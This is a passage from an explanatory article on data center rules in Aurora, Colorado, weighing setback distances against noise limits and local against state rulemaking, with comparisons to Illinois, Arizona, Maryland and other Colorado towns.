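Aurora's 750 feet is more than many places ask for and less than some campaigners want. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends at least half a mile from residential property lines and also cites a 500-foot rule in Tempe, Arizona. The City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026) proposed 1,320 feet from urban homes and from places such as schools. Gilbert, Arizona, considered a much shorter distance, a 200-foot landscaped strip beside residential land, along with a study to show that the data center would meet noise limits. In Maryland, Montgomery County's *Five potential amendments* would add 500 feet to the county's ordinary setbacks beside homes, schools and parks.

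Aurora, Illinois, has already had much the same argument. It paused new data centers in September 2025 and adopted permanent rules in March 2026, according to the city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations*. The rules keep chillers and generators 1,000 to 1,500 feet from homes, the Daily Herald reported. Alderman Shweta Baid tried to increase the distance to half a mile but failed. The city's zoning administrator said even the shorter distances left few places for a data center unless a developer tore down existing buildings.

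The table applies the same assumption to these distances, with equipment that measures 75 decibels at 100 feet:

| Distance | Level outdoors | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 69 decibels | Proposal in Gilbert |
| 500 feet | 61 | Tempe's rule |
| 750 feet | 57 | Proposed ban in Aurora, Colorado |
| 1,000 to 1,500 feet | 55 to 51 | Rules in Aurora, Illinois, for chillers and generators |
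| 1,320 feet | 53 | Proposal in Tucson |
| 2,640 feet | 47 | AI Now's minimum, and the outer line in Aurora, Colorado |

Aurora, Colorado, has more empty land than Aurora, Illinois, so it can keep data centers farther from homes. This is why Wiles' point about industrial land is a good one.

### Distance or a noise limit?

A noise limit controls noise directly and gives developers a reason to buy quieter equipment. Aurora's existing noise limits for businesses vary by zoning and time of day. A data center document from Rush County, Indiana (2026) lists limits of 60 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night, measured at the property line.

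That night limit could be stricter than Aurora's proposed setback. If Trident's 108-acre lot were square, each side would be about 2,170 feet. Equipment in the center would be 1,085 feet from the nearest edge, and the formula gives about 54 decibels at that edge. Vantage would have needed equipment 9 decibels quieter to meet the limit, even with no houses nearby.

Noise limits are hard to enforce because a city can't measure a data center's noise until it is running, and by then the fixes are expensive. In Colorado Springs, a resident named Graham-Becker described four years of noise from a property owned by 3G Venture as "a battle of what was legal, what was not", according to KOAA. The owner put up a shipping container to block the sound, which he said helped at first, but the problems continued through 2022.

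A setback is much easier to enforce than a noise limit because staff can check it on a drawing. It still works when a fan bearing wears out and the fan gets louder, and the distance also dilutes generator exhaust. But it requires quiet data centers to be as far from homes as loud ones.

A noise limit and a minimum distance work well together. The City of Linn Valley has drafted an ordinance that limits noise at the nearest home to 55 dBA by day and 45 at night, and requires data centers to be 500 feet from homes, or 1,000 feet for large facilities. The longer distance for large facilities supports Coffman's argument about size, because a bigger site has more machines and behaves less like a small source. In a growing city, however, a data center may break a limit measured at the nearest home because someone builds a closer house. Measuring noise at the edge of residentially zoned land would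 avoid that, for the same reason Wiles gave for the setback.

The Denver Focal reported that the moratorium also gave Aurora time to consider vibration limits and standards for low-frequency noise. If the Virginia readings are typical, the noise standard would help far more, because neighbors there could probably hear the data centers but not feel their vibrations.

Generators need separate rules. Rush County's document allows tests only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., with 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners. A similar rule would help Jurges if the generators across her street are running for tests, but not if they are running because of outages. Tucson's *Proposed Large Scale Data Center Regulations* would let the city require an on-site liaison to answer noise complaints between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., which leaves out the hours when most people sleep.

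### The Trident and Microsoft sites

The 750-foot ban might not have kept Trident out of Windler. If residential land touched one side of a square 108-acre lot, the ban would have covered about 37 acres and left 71 for buildings that needed about 10 acres. With residential land on all four sides, only about 10 acres would have remained, with no room for generators or a substation.

Requiring conditional use approval would have mattered more. Every part of the lot would have been within half a mile of the residential land along one whole side, so Vantage couldn't have avoided a hearing by moving the buildings. The city could then have refused the project or required quieter equipment, and the council would have had the final say.

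These figures assume the city would measure to the buildings and machinery. If it measured to the edge of the lot, residential land anywhere within 750 feet would have ruled out the whole site. If it measured only to the building's walls, a developer could put generators in the gap between the building and the houses. The Illinois rule avoids that by measuring to the equipment, and Aurora should do the same.

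Microsoft would have more room to comply. Suppose its site runs half a mile north from 56th Avenue, the street is 100 feet wide, and the residential land is on the other side, as Zimmerman said. The ban would reach 650 feet into the site and cover about a quarter of it. Microsoft could build farther north, but nearly all its land would still fall inside the half-mile line and need conditional use approval.

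The new rule probably can't apply to Microsoft's current application, though, because Colorado law generally holds a city to the rules in force when a developer files. Wiles spoke of finding a "compromise" with Microsoft, which suggests she was hoping for a voluntary move.

A noise standard is more likely than a setback to apply to Microsoft's data center. Even if Microsoft gained a vested right to build, it would have to obey general limits on how any property operates. If Aurora set a low-frequency noise limit for every business in the city, it could plausibly enforce that limit at Microsoft's data center and at the nine data centers already in Aurora. Such a limit could help the people closest to 56th Avenue more than the setback would.

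### Who should write the rules?

Miller wanted state rules instead of cities deciding "plot of land by plot of land", which she called a "patchwork approach" in The Denver Focal's November story.

Data center rules in Colorado vary from place to place. Longmont's council voted in June to cap data centers at 100 megawatts, while the town of Lochbuie passed a five-year moratorium, according to News From The States. Longmont's cap would allow a data center with Trident's lowest estimated power demand but not one with its highest. Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction* reported that 71% of Colorado cities had no specific data center rules. A developer that leaves one city can look for another with weaker rules, where residents may have to organize from scratch.

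Green Valley Ranch is partly in Denver and partly in Aurora, and noise carries across the border. To protect everyone nearby, Aurora's setback would also need to count residential land in Denver, where residents can't vote for Aurora's council.

Another reason for state involvement is that local governments are duplicating research. Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations* describes a pause so that staff can study noise, water, power and zoning, and Aurora is doing much the same work. Horton worried about the cost of a noise study in one of Colorado's largest cities, and a small town would find it harder to pay for one. The state could commission the study once and publish a standard method for measuring low-frequency noise.

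The case for local control is that land differs from place to place. A half-mile rule might be easy to meet on the eastern plains but amount to a ban in a built-up suburb. Council members also know which fields will soon have houses on them. In Woodland Park, a council member worried that a carelessly written ordinance could stop a Walmart or a Safeway from having a server room. Tucson tried to avoid that problem by covering only facilities above 25,000 square feet or 20 megawatts, according to the City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026).

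Aurora also got more done than the state in 2026, when Colorado legislators considered two main bills on data centers and passed neither. House Bill 1030 would have exempted data centers from sales and use tax for 20 to 30 years, costing the state at least $29 million a year, according to Construction Owners' *Denver weighs data center moratorium*. Senate Bill 102 would have required new data centers to secure renewable power, stopped utilities from passing infrastructure costs on to households, and barred discounted "economic development" electricity rates for data centers.

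The tax bill died in committee on May 7 and the Senate bill four days later, Rocky Mountain Voice reported. By then, 238 lobbyists working for 221 clients had registered positions on one or both bills. A 2026 bill published by the Colorado General Assembly, apparently an early version of Senate Bill 102, would also have set labor standards and required developers to negotiate community benefit agreements in consultation with the local government. These accounts of the bills don't mention a minimum distance from homes, so even if both had passed, Miller might still have had to ask Aurora for one.

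State rules could also leave the neighbors worse off. If legislators set a 300-foot setback and barred cities from requiring more, Aurora would lose its 750-foot setback. Statewide minimum standards for distance and noise that cities can tighten would be most likely to help Miller. They would protect people in places with no rules and let Aurora keep a stricter one. Legislators return to Denver in January 2027, and the industry will presumably lobby them.
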